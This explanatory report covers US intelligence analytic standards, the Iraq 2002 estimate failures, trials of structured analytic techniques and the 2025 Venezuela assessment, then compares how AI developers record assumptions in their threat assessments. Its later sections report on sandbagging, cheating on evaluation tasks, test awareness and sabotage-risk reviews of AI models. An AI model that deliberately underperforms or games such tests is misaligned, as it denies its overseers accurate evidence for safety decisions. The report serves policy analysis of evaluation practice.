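The director fills in the details through Intelligence Community Directives, which apply to all the agencies. Directive 203 sets the standards for analysis, and Directive 206 governs how analysts cite sources. Both first appeared in 2007. James Clapper, then the director, signed the current version of Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), on January 2, 2015. The current version of Directive 206, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, dates from January 22 of that year, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

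ODNI has since amended Directive 203 at least twice, without changing how analysts must write an assessment. One amendment made the analytic ombuds, who hears analysts' complaints, an independent official. It is dated January 21, 2022, apparently by mistake, because it cites a memorandum signed that August. Another amendment requires every agency to train its analysts in the standards each year. GovCIO Media & Research's *IC Adopts New Standards for Open-Source Intelligence* describes ODNI's update to a supplementary standard on citing publicly available information. Both directives were still on the official list, ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives*, in a copy of July 30, 2026. The list carries a notice that all such policies are "under review for compliance with Executive direction".

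The table matches the errors of 2002 with the present rules and the wording that makes each rule more or less binding.

| Error in 2002 | Present rule | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts did not say that they were relying on Iraq's past behavior to fill gaps | State assumptions that carry an argument or bridge major gaps (203) | "Should" |
| The CIA dismissed the rocket explanation for the tubes | Identify and assess plausible alternative hypotheses (203) | "Should" |
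| Readers could not tell what the confidence levels meant | Use fixed probability terms, and keep them out of sentences that give a confidence level (203) | "Must" |
| Doubts about the trucks disappeared between one group of analysts and the next | Explain how a judgment depends on assumptions (203); cite the most original source (206) | "Should" |
| Four people, one of whom supplied nearly everything, became "multiple" sources | Say which sources really corroborate each other (206) | "Strongly encouraged" |
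| A known fabricator's report stayed in use | Give every cited source an identifier that lets readers find it (206) | "Shall", but with no duty to recall |

Under Directive 203, all analytic products "shall be consistent" with the standards as a whole, so the word "should" does not make them optional. But the directive also allows analysts to apply the standards in a way that suits a product's purpose and production timeline. An office with three weeks to write an estimate could use this as an excuse to apply them loosely.

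### Assumptions, probability and confidence

ODNI's Directive 203 defines assumptions as "suppositions used to frame or support an argument". When an argument depends on one, analysts should say so and explain what would follow if it were wrong. They should also, where appropriate, name signs that would change the judgment. Under this rule, the agencies might have written in October 2002 that Iraq had hidden weapons until 1995 and that they assumed its policy had not changed. They would have added that, if the policy had changed, they had little evidence of any remaining weapons, and that repeated unannounced inspections that found nothing would lower their estimate.

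Analysts can do this only if they notice the assumption. The assumption about Saddam Hussein's motives seemed too obvious to need defending, and the directive includes no method for finding such assumptions.

Analysts must express probabilities by choosing from two sets of terms with fixed meanings. The last column of the table shows the terms that fit the example calculations from earlier sections.

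| Permitted terms | Probability | Example from the Iraq case (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance; remote | 1–5% | |
| Very unlikely; highly improbable | 5–20% | Tubes are for centrifuges, given their exact dimensions: 7% |
| Unlikely; improbable | 20–45% | The whole argument from trucks to new chemical production is right: 41% |
| Roughly even chance; roughly even odds | 45–55% | Iraq is producing chemical weapons, given two arguments that share an assumption: 46% |
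| Likely; probable | 55–80% | Iraq has weapons, after ten failed searches with a 10% chance each: 76% |
| Very likely; highly probable | 80–95% | The same, with a 2% chance each: 88% |
| Almost certain; nearly certain | 95–99% | |

The scale helps only readers who know it. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, asked 924 people online to interpret the directive's terms in short texts. Without a guide, their interpretations matched the official meanings 32% of the time on average. When the numbers appeared in brackets after the words, agreement rose to 66%. A table that readers could open in a separate window did not help much. Directive 203 does not require analysts to print the numbers in the text, although that was the only format that worked.

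Confidence is different from likelihood. A person who has examined a die can be highly confident that a six is unlikely. Under Directive 203, analysts may base their confidence on the logic and evidence behind a judgment, including the quantity and quality of the sources, and on their understanding of the topic. They must not put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, because readers might confuse the two. But the directive does not define "high", "moderate" and "low" confidence, so two agencies can use the same word for different amounts of evidence.

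### Citing sources and withdrawing bad ones

Directive 206 requires an endnote whenever a specific judgment depends on a source. The note should cite the most original source available. This would have ruled out citing a magazine article that quoted a defector when the defector's own report was already in the files. ODNI also encourages a source summary statement describing how strong the evidence is overall, which sources matter most, and which are "meaningfully corroborative or conflicting".

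Readers of an honest summary statement on the mobile biological plants would have learned that nearly all the information came from Curveball. The summary statement is probably the most useful of the new rules for preventing a repeat of the Curveball error, but it is optional. An analyst who leaves it out could cite 100 reports from the same defector in 100 correct endnotes and still comply with the directive.

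Directive 206 normally requires analysts to take their description of an intelligence source from the original report. If the report is misleading, the error passes into the assessment. Under this rule, an analyst would have copied the DIA's label "considered reliable" for the exile group's defector. Analysts may change a description if they explain why, but these analysts had not seen the interviewing officer's doubts.

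Public versions get no such protection, because agencies must remove the sourcing information before they publish a product. They have good reason to keep their sources secret, but readers of a future white paper would again have to take the agencies' word for the strength of the evidence.

The rules on withdrawing bad reports are weaker still. The WMD Commission thought that a uniform requirement to recall or reissue a fabricator's reports could have kept the DIA's discredited source out of the estimate and Powell's speech. To work, a recall has to mark the report, identify the assessments that relied on it, and warn the people who read them. The identifiers in Directive 206 help agencies find the affected assessments, but neither Directive 203 nor Directive 206 requires an agency to mark the bad report or warn anyone.

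### An early example: Iran in 2007

In November 2007 the National Intelligence Council completed an estimate on Iran's nuclear intentions and capabilities, and published the Key Judgments the next month. The introductory pages describe how NIEs had changed since 2002. The heads of the collecting agencies now had to submit formal assessments of the strengths, weaknesses and credibility of the sources behind the critical judgments. A standard box explained what phrases such as "we judge" meant and how confidence differed from likelihood. Drafters were also supposed to explain disagreements and display them prominently in the Key Judgments.

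Unlike their predecessors on Iraq, the drafters wrote that they did not assume Iran intended to acquire nuclear weapons, and that they did assume the basic structure and goals of its leadership would stay much as they had been since 1989.

The agencies then reversed their 2005 judgment, made with high confidence, that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons. They now judged with high confidence that Iran had stopped its nuclear weapons program in the fall of 2003, and they printed a table comparing the old judgments with the new. The Department of Energy and the council itself had only moderate confidence that Iran had halted the entire program, and the first Key Judgment included this reservation.

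The result was still easy to misread. In a footnote, the agencies defined "nuclear weapons program" as weapons design and secret work on uranium. This left out the uranium Iran was continuing to enrich at a declared plant, which could one day have supplied the material for a bomb. Critics objected that the opening sentence made Iran sound less dangerous than the whole estimate did. The drafters also wrote with "moderate confidence" that Iran "probably" would be able to produce enough material for a weapon between 2010 and 2015, mixing the confidence and likelihood scales in a way that Directive 203 now prohibits.

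The main judgment has held up fairly well. In 2015 the IAEA concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to a nuclear explosive until the end of 2003, and that some activities continued afterward. But the agencies had obtained new intelligence in 2007, so the reforms may not have caused the reversal.

### The key assumptions check

Structured analytic techniques are set procedures for reasoning through an intelligence question. They make analysts write down their steps so colleagues can examine them. Directive 203 requires analysts to use "reasoning techniques and practical mechanisms that reveal and mitigate bias", but does not name any.

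The simplest is the key assumptions check. The US government's training manual *A Tradecraft Primer* (2009) divides it into four steps, which the table applies to the judgment about chemical production in Iraq.

| Step | Applied to the trucks |
|---|---|
| Write down the current conclusion | Iraq has resumed making chemical weapons |
| List every premise, stated or not, that must be true for the conclusion to hold | Samarra-type tankers accompany chemical munitions and rarely accompany ordinary ones |
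| Ask why each premise must be true and whether it holds under all conditions | Iraq used such a truck for chemical decontamination before 1991; nobody has checked how often these trucks now serve as fire protection |
| Keep the premises the conclusion cannot do without, and say what would undermine them | Tankers turning up regularly at depots that hold only ordinary ammunition |

The last entry could have prompted the agencies to ask imagery analysts to count tankers at depots that nobody suspected.

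The check takes little time, but analysts who share a belief may leave it off the list, so the manual suggests asking people from outside the team.

### The analysis of competing hypotheses

Richards Heuer, a former CIA officer, developed a more elaborate procedure to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and to discount the rest. In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), he sets out eight steps for the analysis of competing hypotheses, or ACH:

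1. List all the reasonable hypotheses, preferably with people who hold different views.
2. List the significant evidence and arguments for and against each, including things one would expect to see but does not.
3. Draw a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. Work across each row, asking whether that item is consistent with each hypothesis.
4. Refine the matrix. Reword or add hypotheses, and remove evidence that fits all of them equally well.
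5. Draw tentative conclusions by trying to disprove hypotheses. The one with the least evidence against it is usually the most likely.
6. Check how far the conclusion depends on a few critical items, and what would happen if they were wrong or deceptive.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, including those that came second and third.
8. Name future events that would show that the situation is different from what the analyst thinks.

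For the aluminum tubes, the third step would have helped most. Evidence that the tubes could serve as rotors is consistent with a centrifuge program, but also with a rocket program, because a rocket tube may happen to be strong enough to spin. The analyst would therefore remove it in the fourth step. Evidence that the tubes match the Nasser 81 in length, diameter, wall thickness and alloy would stay, because it fits a rocket program much better than a centrifuge program.

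Counting inconsistencies can mislead, however. Suppose three items of evidence count against hypothesis A, each twice as likely if B is true. One item counts against B, and it is ten times as likely if A is true. The count is three to one against A. But if the items are independent, the evidence as a whole favors A:

10 ÷ (2 × 2 × 2) = 1.25

A matrix also counts one source several times if the analyst gives each of its reports a separate row. Heuer warned that the matrix should not dictate the conclusion, but an analyst who adjusts the result by judgment may bring back the bias the matrix was supposed to remove.

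### What the trials found

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to work with or without the technique (ACH) on a problem for which the researchers could calculate the correct probabilities. They then coded the analysts' written accounts of their reasoning. The analysts trained in ACH did not follow all its steps. The evidence that ACH reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and there were signs that it could make judgments less consistent and less accurate.

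Whitesmith (2019), in *The efficacy of ACH in mitigating serial position effects and confirmation bias*, tested the version of Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) that the British government taught its analysts. Serial position effects occur when the order in which people receive information affects how much weight they give it. Whitesmith found that ACH had no statistically significant effect on how many participants showed these effects or confirmation bias. The result does not rule out a small benefit, but it does not support the claim that ACH removes bias.

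*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) compared the accuracy of probability judgments by analysts with and without ACH. The ACH group was somewhat better at judging which information was useful, but the control group's final probabilities were slightly more accurate. The paper shares two authors with the 2019 trial, so the two should not count as fully independent results.

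The researchers got a much larger improvement from simple arithmetic. They first corrected each analyst's probabilities to add up properly. For example, an analyst who gives 50%, 40% and 30% to three hypotheses, exactly one of which must be true, has assigned a total of 120% instead of 100%. One correction is to subtract about 6.7 points from each. The researchers then combined the corrected judgments of several analysts. Together, the two steps reduced the average error by 61%.

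Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin (2020) obtained a similar result in *Improving probability judgment in intelligence analysis*. They compared ACH with a procedure based on Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities that earlier sections used. Neither method improved accuracy or helped people deal with correlated evidence, and ACH made their probabilities less coherent. Correcting and averaging the judgments again produced large gains. The Bayesian calculations in earlier sections can show what a conclusion depends on, but people who use the formula with poor inputs will not necessarily reach better answers.

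RAND's 2016 review, *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce), found that the agencies were using the techniques more but did not systematically evaluate whether they worked. In a small pilot study, papers that used them generally covered a wider range of possible outcomes and implications than other papers. That would have been useful in 2002, when nobody wrote about the possibility that Iraq had disarmed. But the study did not randomly assign analysts to use the techniques, and covering more outcomes does not mean the probabilities are right.

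Defenders of the techniques can reasonably argue that the experiments miss some of the benefits. Participants solved artificial problems in a short time, mostly alone, while a real team may work on a question for months. None of the trials measured whether a written matrix helps a reviewer find the step where an argument fails, which it can do even if it doesn't help the analyst who wrote it.

In *Restructuring structured analytic techniques in intelligence*, Chang, Berdini and colleagues (2018) argue more generally that most biases have an opposite, so a technique that pushes overconfident analysts toward caution can make cautious ones underconfident. Breaking a problem into many subjective steps can also introduce random error at each step. The US agencies had good reason to worry about erring in either direction, because they had underestimated Iraq's nuclear program in 1990 and overestimated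 it in 2002.

Nobody appears to have published a comparable controlled trial of the key assumptions check. Directive 203 requires analysts to state linchpin assumptions and to assess alternatives, but there is no good public evidence that either requirement makes judgments more accurate. Even without such evidence, there is a weaker case for stating assumptions, because readers cannot question an assumption they do not know about.

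### Whether reviewers agree

Congress wanted regular reviews of finished intelligence, and Directive 203 requires each agency to evaluate its own products against the standards. These reviews are of little use if two reviewers grade the same report differently.

In *Better Together* (2019), Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues had 15 raters score 64 reports on hypothetical intelligence problems, using a scoring guide based on Directive 203. The raters had been trained and had practiced applying the guide consistently. Their individual scores were still unreliable, but the reliability of scores averaged across groups of raters was good to excellent. The researchers recommended at least three raters for each report and expected reports on real intelligence problems to be harder to grade.

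A standard formula shows why averaging helps. Let r be the reliability of one rater, meaning the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between reports. For k raters whose errors are independent, the reliability of their average is:

kr ÷ [1 + (k − 1)r]

If r is 0.4, for example, averaging three raters' scores gives a reliability of 0.67, and averaging six gives 0.80. The gain depends on the raters' errors being independent. Raters who share a political preference, or who know what score their superior expects, will agree more without being any more accurate.

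High agreement among raters also would not prove that the standards identify the better judgments. Raters could all give full marks to a well-sourced, carefully worded paper whose conclusion is wrong. Accuracy is one of the nine tradecraft standards in Directive 203, but reviewers can seldom check it when a report appears.

### The Venezuela assessment of April 2025

In 2025, analysts applied the rules under pressure in a politically sensitive assessment. On March 15, President Donald Trump invoked the 18th-century Alien Enemies Act to deport alleged members of the Venezuelan gang Tren de Aragua. He claimed that Nicolás Maduro's government was directing the gang's operations in the United States. On April 7, the National Intelligence Council contradicted him in a memorandum, *Venezuela* (2025). According to FactCheck.org's *Intelligence Memo Undercuts Trump’s Immigration Argument*, the council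 judged that Maduro's government "probably does not have a policy of cooperating" with the gang and was not directing its U.S. operations.

The council handled missing evidence much better than the drafters of the Iraq estimate had. It reported that the agencies had not seen the government directing the gang, and explained that this mattered because such direction would probably require extensive coordination and funding that the agencies would detect. Readers could see the assumption about detection and challenge it. The council also gave other reasons, including armed clashes between the gang and Venezuelan security forces and the gang's loose structure.

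Analysts were equally open about weak sources. Some reports came from people detained in the United States, who might have made false claims to get lighter treatment. Other reports alleged that officials had given the gang money or material support, but the council said it could not verify the sources' access to that information. Readers of the Iraq estimate got no such warning about Curveball.

The FBI disagreed in part, and the council printed its view. FBI analysts accepted the main assessment but thought that some Venezuelan officials were helping gang members migrate to the United States and using them as proxies. The council noted that this view was based on reporting as of February 2024, so readers could see that the information was more than a year old. Elsewhere the council wrote that "most of the IC" (intelligence community) considered such reports not credible. *What's Normal—and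 What's Not—About ODNI's Request to Revise the NIC's Intelligence Assessment*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, identifies the FBI as the exception behind the word "most". The phrase was therefore easier to interpret than "most agencies" had been in 2002.

The FBI had set out its view with "medium confidence" in an internal memorandum of January 2025, according to the Miami Herald's *Venezuela weaponized Tren de Aragua gang to hurt the U.S., FBI warned*. Latin Times, citing The New York Times, reported that the memorandum relied on seven detained migrants and acknowledged other possible explanations. An ODNI official told FactCheck.org that the FBI's information was the most robust available, because the bureau investigates the gang inside the United States while other agencies had devoted few resources to the gang. This argument is somewhat persuasive for the gang's activities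 in American cities, but less so for decisions made in Caracas.

Officials nevertheless used the assessments selectively. On April 21, two weeks after the memorandum, Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, said her office "fully supports the assessment" that the gang was acting with the Maduro government's support. In a speech on April 29, Trump said the FBI had assessed that a foreign regime had sent the gangs, although the FBI's printed dissent referred only to some officials. The ACLU's *Petitioners-Appellants’ Opposed Motion for Leave to Supplement the Record* (2025), filed for migrants fighting deportation, objected that the government had relied heavily on the FBI's assessment without submitting the council's. The motion gives only one side's account, and the government opposed it.

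The public did learn of the disagreement much faster than in 2002. ODNI released a redacted copy on May 5 under the Freedom of Information Act, four weeks after the council finished it.

### What happened to the council

Before the April memorandum, ODNI had asked the council to revise its work on Venezuela. The New York Times reported that an aide to Gabbard had wanted changes so that nobody could use the document against her or the President. Senior officials may ask analysts to reconsider a judgment, but Directive 203 does not allow political embarrassment as a reason. The analysts kept their main conclusion.

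On May 13, eight days after the release, Gabbard removed Mike Collins, the council's acting chairman, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof. According to Colorado Politics' *Gabbard purges ‘Biden holdovers’ on National Intelligence Council* (2025), ODNI officials cited whistleblower complaints that Collins had been "deliberately undermining" Trump's agenda. *Gabbard fires 2 top intelligence officials, changes who preps Trump’s daily brief* (Klepper, 2025) reported that her office accused both of opposing the President without giving examples. Gabbard also moved the council from the CIA's buildings to ODNI's, saying she wanted to end the politicization of intelligence.

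The timing suggests that the firings were connected to the memorandum but does not prove it, and new administrations often replace senior officials. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, argued that without evidence to justify the firings, analysts could only conclude that their jobs depended on supporting the President's agenda. Analysts might draw that conclusion whatever Gabbard's reason was.

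The CIA then stopped writing assessments jointly with the council, according to interviews with current and former officials in Banco and Landay (2026), *US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say*. NDTV's *US Intelligence Sharing On Iran, Other Threats Slowed Under Trump*, a fuller text of their Reuters article, reports that the council had relied heavily on the CIA for subjects such as Iran and Russia. Two people familiar with the matter said the council's output had slowed, and five officials said none of its assessments had focused on the war in Iran. ODNI replied that output was close to its historical level, and the CIA said that it "participates fully". One official said the CIA had resumed joint work on some assessments in recent months.

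Gabbard resigned in June 2026. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *ODNI deputy director pushed out amid Pulte shakeup* that the acting director removed about 50 ODNI staff within days. Jay Clayton became director in August, and an unnamed US official told Reuters that Clayton valued the council more than Gabbard had. Intelligence Online reported in *L'analyse se réorganise dans une ODNI en perte de vitesse* (2026) that by late October ODNI's head of analysis had gained powers, but relations with the CIA and the White House remained tense.

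### Standards as grounds for retraction

Leaders can also use analytic standards against past work. Lyngaas (2026) reported in *CIA retracts intel reports that agency says failed to meet standards* that the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, ordered the agency in February 2026 to retract or substantially revise 19 reports for failing to meet standards of tradecraft and political independence. The President's Intelligence Advisory Board had picked them out of hundreds from the past decade, and an internal review led by the CIA's deputy director agreed. The three reports that the agency published dated from the Obama, first Trump and Biden administrations and concerned LGBT activists in the Middle East, women in violent white extremism, and contraception during the pandemic.

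The WMD Commission wanted agencies to retract flawed reports more reliably. But in The Contrarian's *When Intelligence Judgments Become the Problem*, a former senior intelligence officer questioned the CIA's retractions. He had read the three of the 19 reports that are public and found clear judgments, cited evidence and no policy advocacy. He thought the CIA had not made its case and that the retractions could teach analysts which conclusions were acceptable.

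Marcoci and colleagues found in their experiment that a single expert is an unreliable judge of whether a report meets the standards, which is a reason for caution about both verdicts. The CIA used more than one reviewer, but its internal review apparently started from a list that the President's board had already flagged, so the two verdicts were not independent. In a fairer test, several reviewers would have separately scored the 19 reports mixed with others from the same years, without knowing which ones the board had criticized.

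Two former officials and a current one told Reuters that some analysts now avoid writing assessments that conflict with the White House's views, but they did not say which topics were affected. Curlee (2026), in *What They Want to Hear*, argues that firings and the loss of security clearances are leading analysts to stay silent, despite the standards, layers of review and ombudsmen meant to protect them. Curlee, a former CIA analyst, has a personal stake in the subject, since she says she lost her White House post in 2025 because she is transgender. But the problem she describes would be hard for any reviewer to detect, because Directive 203 lets reviewers grade the assessments that analysts write, not the ones they decide not to write.

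## How AI threat assessments record their assumptions today

US intelligence analysts follow rules set by Congress and the Director of National Intelligence, while AI developers write most of the rules for their own threat assessments. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organization GovAI, these company frameworks have also served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union.

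OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* for models covered by California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act. But in announcing it in May, OpenAI (2026) said that its own Preparedness Framework remained the foundation for managing the most serious risks and included practices that go beyond the law. Much of what an assessment must contain therefore depends on the developer's policy.

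### From a threat model to a decision

A capability-based assessment estimates how much harm could follow from what an AI system can do. Assessors choose a threat model, which describes who could cause harm and by what steps. They set a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards. Then they test the system, infer from the results what people could do with it in the real world, and decide whether to release it and with what safeguards.

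One example is the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons in the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The policy's current version, 3.4, took effect on July 8. A model crosses the threshold if a well-resourced team could use it to do work that would otherwise require one of a few hundred leading specialists. The table follows this example through the five steps. The assumptions in the last column are inferred from the reasoning, except the one about scarce expertise, which Anthropic states.

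| Step | In the weapons example | Assumption it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs develops a new weapon | Such teams are the likely attackers, and would go about it this way |
| Capability threshold | The model can replace a leading specialist | Scarce expertise is the main barrier |
| Tests | Assessors measure how much of the specialist's work the model can do | The tests resemble the real work, and the model does its best on them |
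| Inference to harm | Assessors estimate whether the team would succeed | The other obstacles are about as hard as the assessors think |
| Decision | Anthropic releases the model with safeguards | The safeguards hold against people who try to get around them or steal the model |

Anthropic writes in the threshold itself that scarce expertise "is currently the primary barrier", so a biologist who thinks laboratory practice or materials matter more can dispute this. If the biologist is right, a model that replaced a specialist would add less danger than the threshold implies.

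The company also specifies that a team would "otherwise" need a specialist in a world with only the best AI models of 2023. This baseline matters because uplift, the improvement a model makes to what people can do, depends on what they had before. Suppose a team has a 10% chance of success with the models of 2023, and each of five later models multiplies that chance by 1.2. An assessor who compares each model only with the previous one will report five small increases, even though the team's chance has risen to about 25%.

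The tests assume that a model that fails a task cannot do it, which is hard to check. A model that completes a task without cheating can do it, but one that fails may have an ability the testers did not bring out. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. The company believed the risk that it had seriously underestimated its models was low, according to Anthropic (2026), a page that keeps the policy's history. The disclosure showed readers both what the tests had lacked and how much Anthropic thought it mattered.

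A model might also do badly on tests on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) listed sandbagging among the areas for which the company was still developing threat models and advanced tests. The company had mature tests for biological, chemical and cyber capabilities, but not for whether a model was holding back on those tests. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that by September 2026 OpenAI was recommending that developers set limits beyond which work must stop and track whether models recognize that they are being tested.

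Anthropic used to rely on tests it had specified in advance. In 2024 it began to require an argument that a model is far enough from each threshold, because predefined tests can miss new risks or raise concern too early. The change lets assessors use better tests as they become available. It also lets them choose evidence after seeing some of the results, so a reader depends more on how good the argument is and how openly the assessors state its assumptions.

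### How a scoring choice changes a time horizon

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that tests AI systems. One of its best-known measures is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In June 2026 METR gave three estimates of the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model: 11.3 hours, about 71 hours and more than 270 hours. METR used the same model and tasks for all three but scored cheating differently, and it called none of the estimates robust.

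Cheating here means getting a passing score without doing the task as intended. An evaluator can count such an attempt as a failure, leave it out, or count it as a success. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at tasks that take people 20 hours. It completes 40 honestly, fails 30 and cheats on 30.

| Treatment of the 30 cheated attempts | Success rate | Assumption behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 40 of 100, or 40% | The model could not have done these tasks honestly |
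| Leave out | 40 of 70, or 57% | It would have done as well on them as on the rest |
| Count as successes | 70 of 100, or 70% | It could have done them all honestly, or cheating is as good as doing the task |

With the first treatment, 20 hours is beyond the model's horizon. With the other two, it is within it.

How to count a cheated task depends on the threat model. Counting it as a failure is reasonable if the worry is that a model could replace engineers, because nobody can use the work. But an assessor who worries that a model could break out of a test environment may be looking for the ability to find a way around the rules. Readers would not have seen this choice if only the 11.3-hour figure had been published.

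METR also has to choose a curve. It does not have tasks of every length, so it fits a curve to the model's successes and failures and reads off the point where success falls to 50%. A simple version is:

chance of success = 1 ÷ [1 + (t ÷ h)^b]

Here t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose the longest tasks in a test take people 16 hours and a model completes 70% of them. If b is 1, the horizon is about 37 hours. If b is 0.5, it is about 87 hours. Both horizons fit the same result at 16 hours, and the difference between them comes from an assumption about longer tasks, which nobody has tested.

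METR addressed such choices in a March 2026 note, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*. A correction that month lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Cheating makes a much larger difference, with METR's highest figure more than 20 times its lowest.

### What counts as dramatic acceleration

Developers also build assumptions into their thresholds. Anthropic has a threshold for AI systems that automate AI research, because such systems could cause all the other threats it considers to develop very quickly. A model crosses this threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The company also counts the threshold as crossed if the pace of AI progress doubles, the doubling is plausibly due in large part to automation, and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

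Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one. If a normal year multiplies the effective scale of AI systems by 9, a year at double the pace multiplies it by 9 × 9, or 81. Anthropic distinguishes this from making researchers twice as productive, since doubling their productivity may not double the pace of progress.

In July 2026 Anthropic settled a harder case, in which AI progress would have slowed to half its usual pace but AI tools doubled it back to normal. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold. It reasoned that if other causes kept offsetting the speedup from AI, the trend would more likely continue than accelerate.

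The reasoning is sound as long as the slowdown lasts. If a shortage of computing power caused the slowdown and then ended, the underlying pace would return to normal, and the same AI tools would bring the total pace to twice normal. Anthropic could then cross its threshold without any improvement in its models. The company published its reasoning in the policy's changelog, including the condition about the offsetting slowdown, so critics can see exactly which assumption to dispute. It also conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

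In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the threshold, but said that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a separate report on the risk that the model might sabotage its users' or developer's work.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI require

Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. In it, the company must explain how it chose its threat models, give test results and other evidence for each AI model covered, and describe its safeguards and how well they work. It must then analyze the risk that remains from each threat, give an overall assessment, and explain whether the benefits justify the risk.

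The policy comes closest to requiring a list of assumptions when Anthropic makes a marginal risk argument, which holds that its models add little danger because other companies' models are dangerous too. If this argument helps justify going ahead while the industry's overall risk is high, the company must report what it knows about competitors and how the comparison affected its assessment. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company, must approve the report.

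Anthropic defines marginal risk by comparison with risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Calling those risks unavoidable is an assumption, since one developer's decision to go ahead can influence what the others do. Anthropic partly recognizes this in its policy by promising to delay its most capable models in some situations where competitors have strong safety measures.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a "High" threshold for capabilities that could amplify existing routes to severe harm and a "Critical" threshold for those that could open new ones. The company tracks a capability only if the risk is "plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable". Requiring a risk to be measurable keeps the framework practical, but dangers that nobody knows how to measure may get less attention as a result. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework,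 much of which dated from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

The following month, OpenAI issued guidelines for an earlier stage, reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any such training run on the company's most advanced models continues. OpenAI would like this documentation to become a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The company calls this an "aspirational north star" and accepts that making such cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

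The table compares the two companies' rules. The OpenAI column covers only training runs and relies mainly on 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report on the guidelines. "Not found" means that no such rule turned up, though one may exist.

| What a reader would want | Anthropic: Risk Reports | OpenAI: training guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions stated | Separate list: not found. Reasoning required for each threat; extra detail for marginal-risk arguments | Separate list: not found. A new problem that could invalidate the case triggers plans to pause training |
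| Sources traceable | Test results and other evidence required; every redaction disclosed | Tamper-proof records of what AI agents did; auditors can check the case |
| Uncertainty expressed | Remaining risk analyzed; fixed scale for probability or confidence not found | Second, independent assessment of the risk; fixed scale not found |
| Dissent recorded | Internal feedback goes to the chief executive, board and trust; duty to publish it not found | Another team member writes a dissent, and the training team must answer it |
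| Outside review | Required in limited circumstances, or if the trust requests it | Internal oversight bodies get access; required outside review not found |

OpenAI's rule on dissent is the stronger of the two. It requires someone to look for holes in every safety case, so a weak argument does not go unchallenged just because everyone nearby agrees with it. The dissent goes with the case to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the training run. But a person assigned to disagree may do it half-heartedly, and the guidelines leave the decision with people inside the company.

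Anthropic relies more on employees to raise problems voluntarily. It must show the unredacted report to at least 200 employees, and staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously. This gives many people the chance to spot a bad assumption, but none of them is responsible for finding one.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes safety cases as a process the company has already introduced. In early October, OpenAI had dismissed Jasmine Wang, who co-led the safety-cases program, and two other safety researchers. Korbak, Wang and Balesni warned in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI replied that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information and that it had never fired anyone for raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends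 firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

Outsiders cannot tell who is right about the reason for the dismissals. The letter's claim about fear among the staff could be true even if OpenAI is right. An employee nervous about criticizing a project led by a senior colleague will probably write a mild dissent.

As of 2025, Google DeepMind had also arranged for internal bodies such as its AGI Safety Council to approve the response plan when a model reached an alert threshold, according to a passage quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), a comparison on the forum LessWrong.

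### What outside reviewers objected to

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports, with access to nonpublic material. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examines Anthropic's argument that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. Anthropic extended this conclusion to future models within a specified range. This extension depended on the assumption that later models would resemble the earlier ones in the ways that mattered, though the stated range at least gave reviewers something to test.

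The report on Claude Opus 4.6 led to a longer exchange. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the version of February 11. Anthropic gave METR a changed version on March 3, and METR (2026) published a review of each, expecting the public report to be updated to match the later one. In the second review, METR thought that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly but found weaknesses in the reasoning in several places. It disagreed mainly about how sensitive Anthropic's alignment testing was. These tests look for signs that a model is pursuing goals its developer did not intend. If they would usually miss those signs, a clean result is only weak evidence that the model has no such goals.

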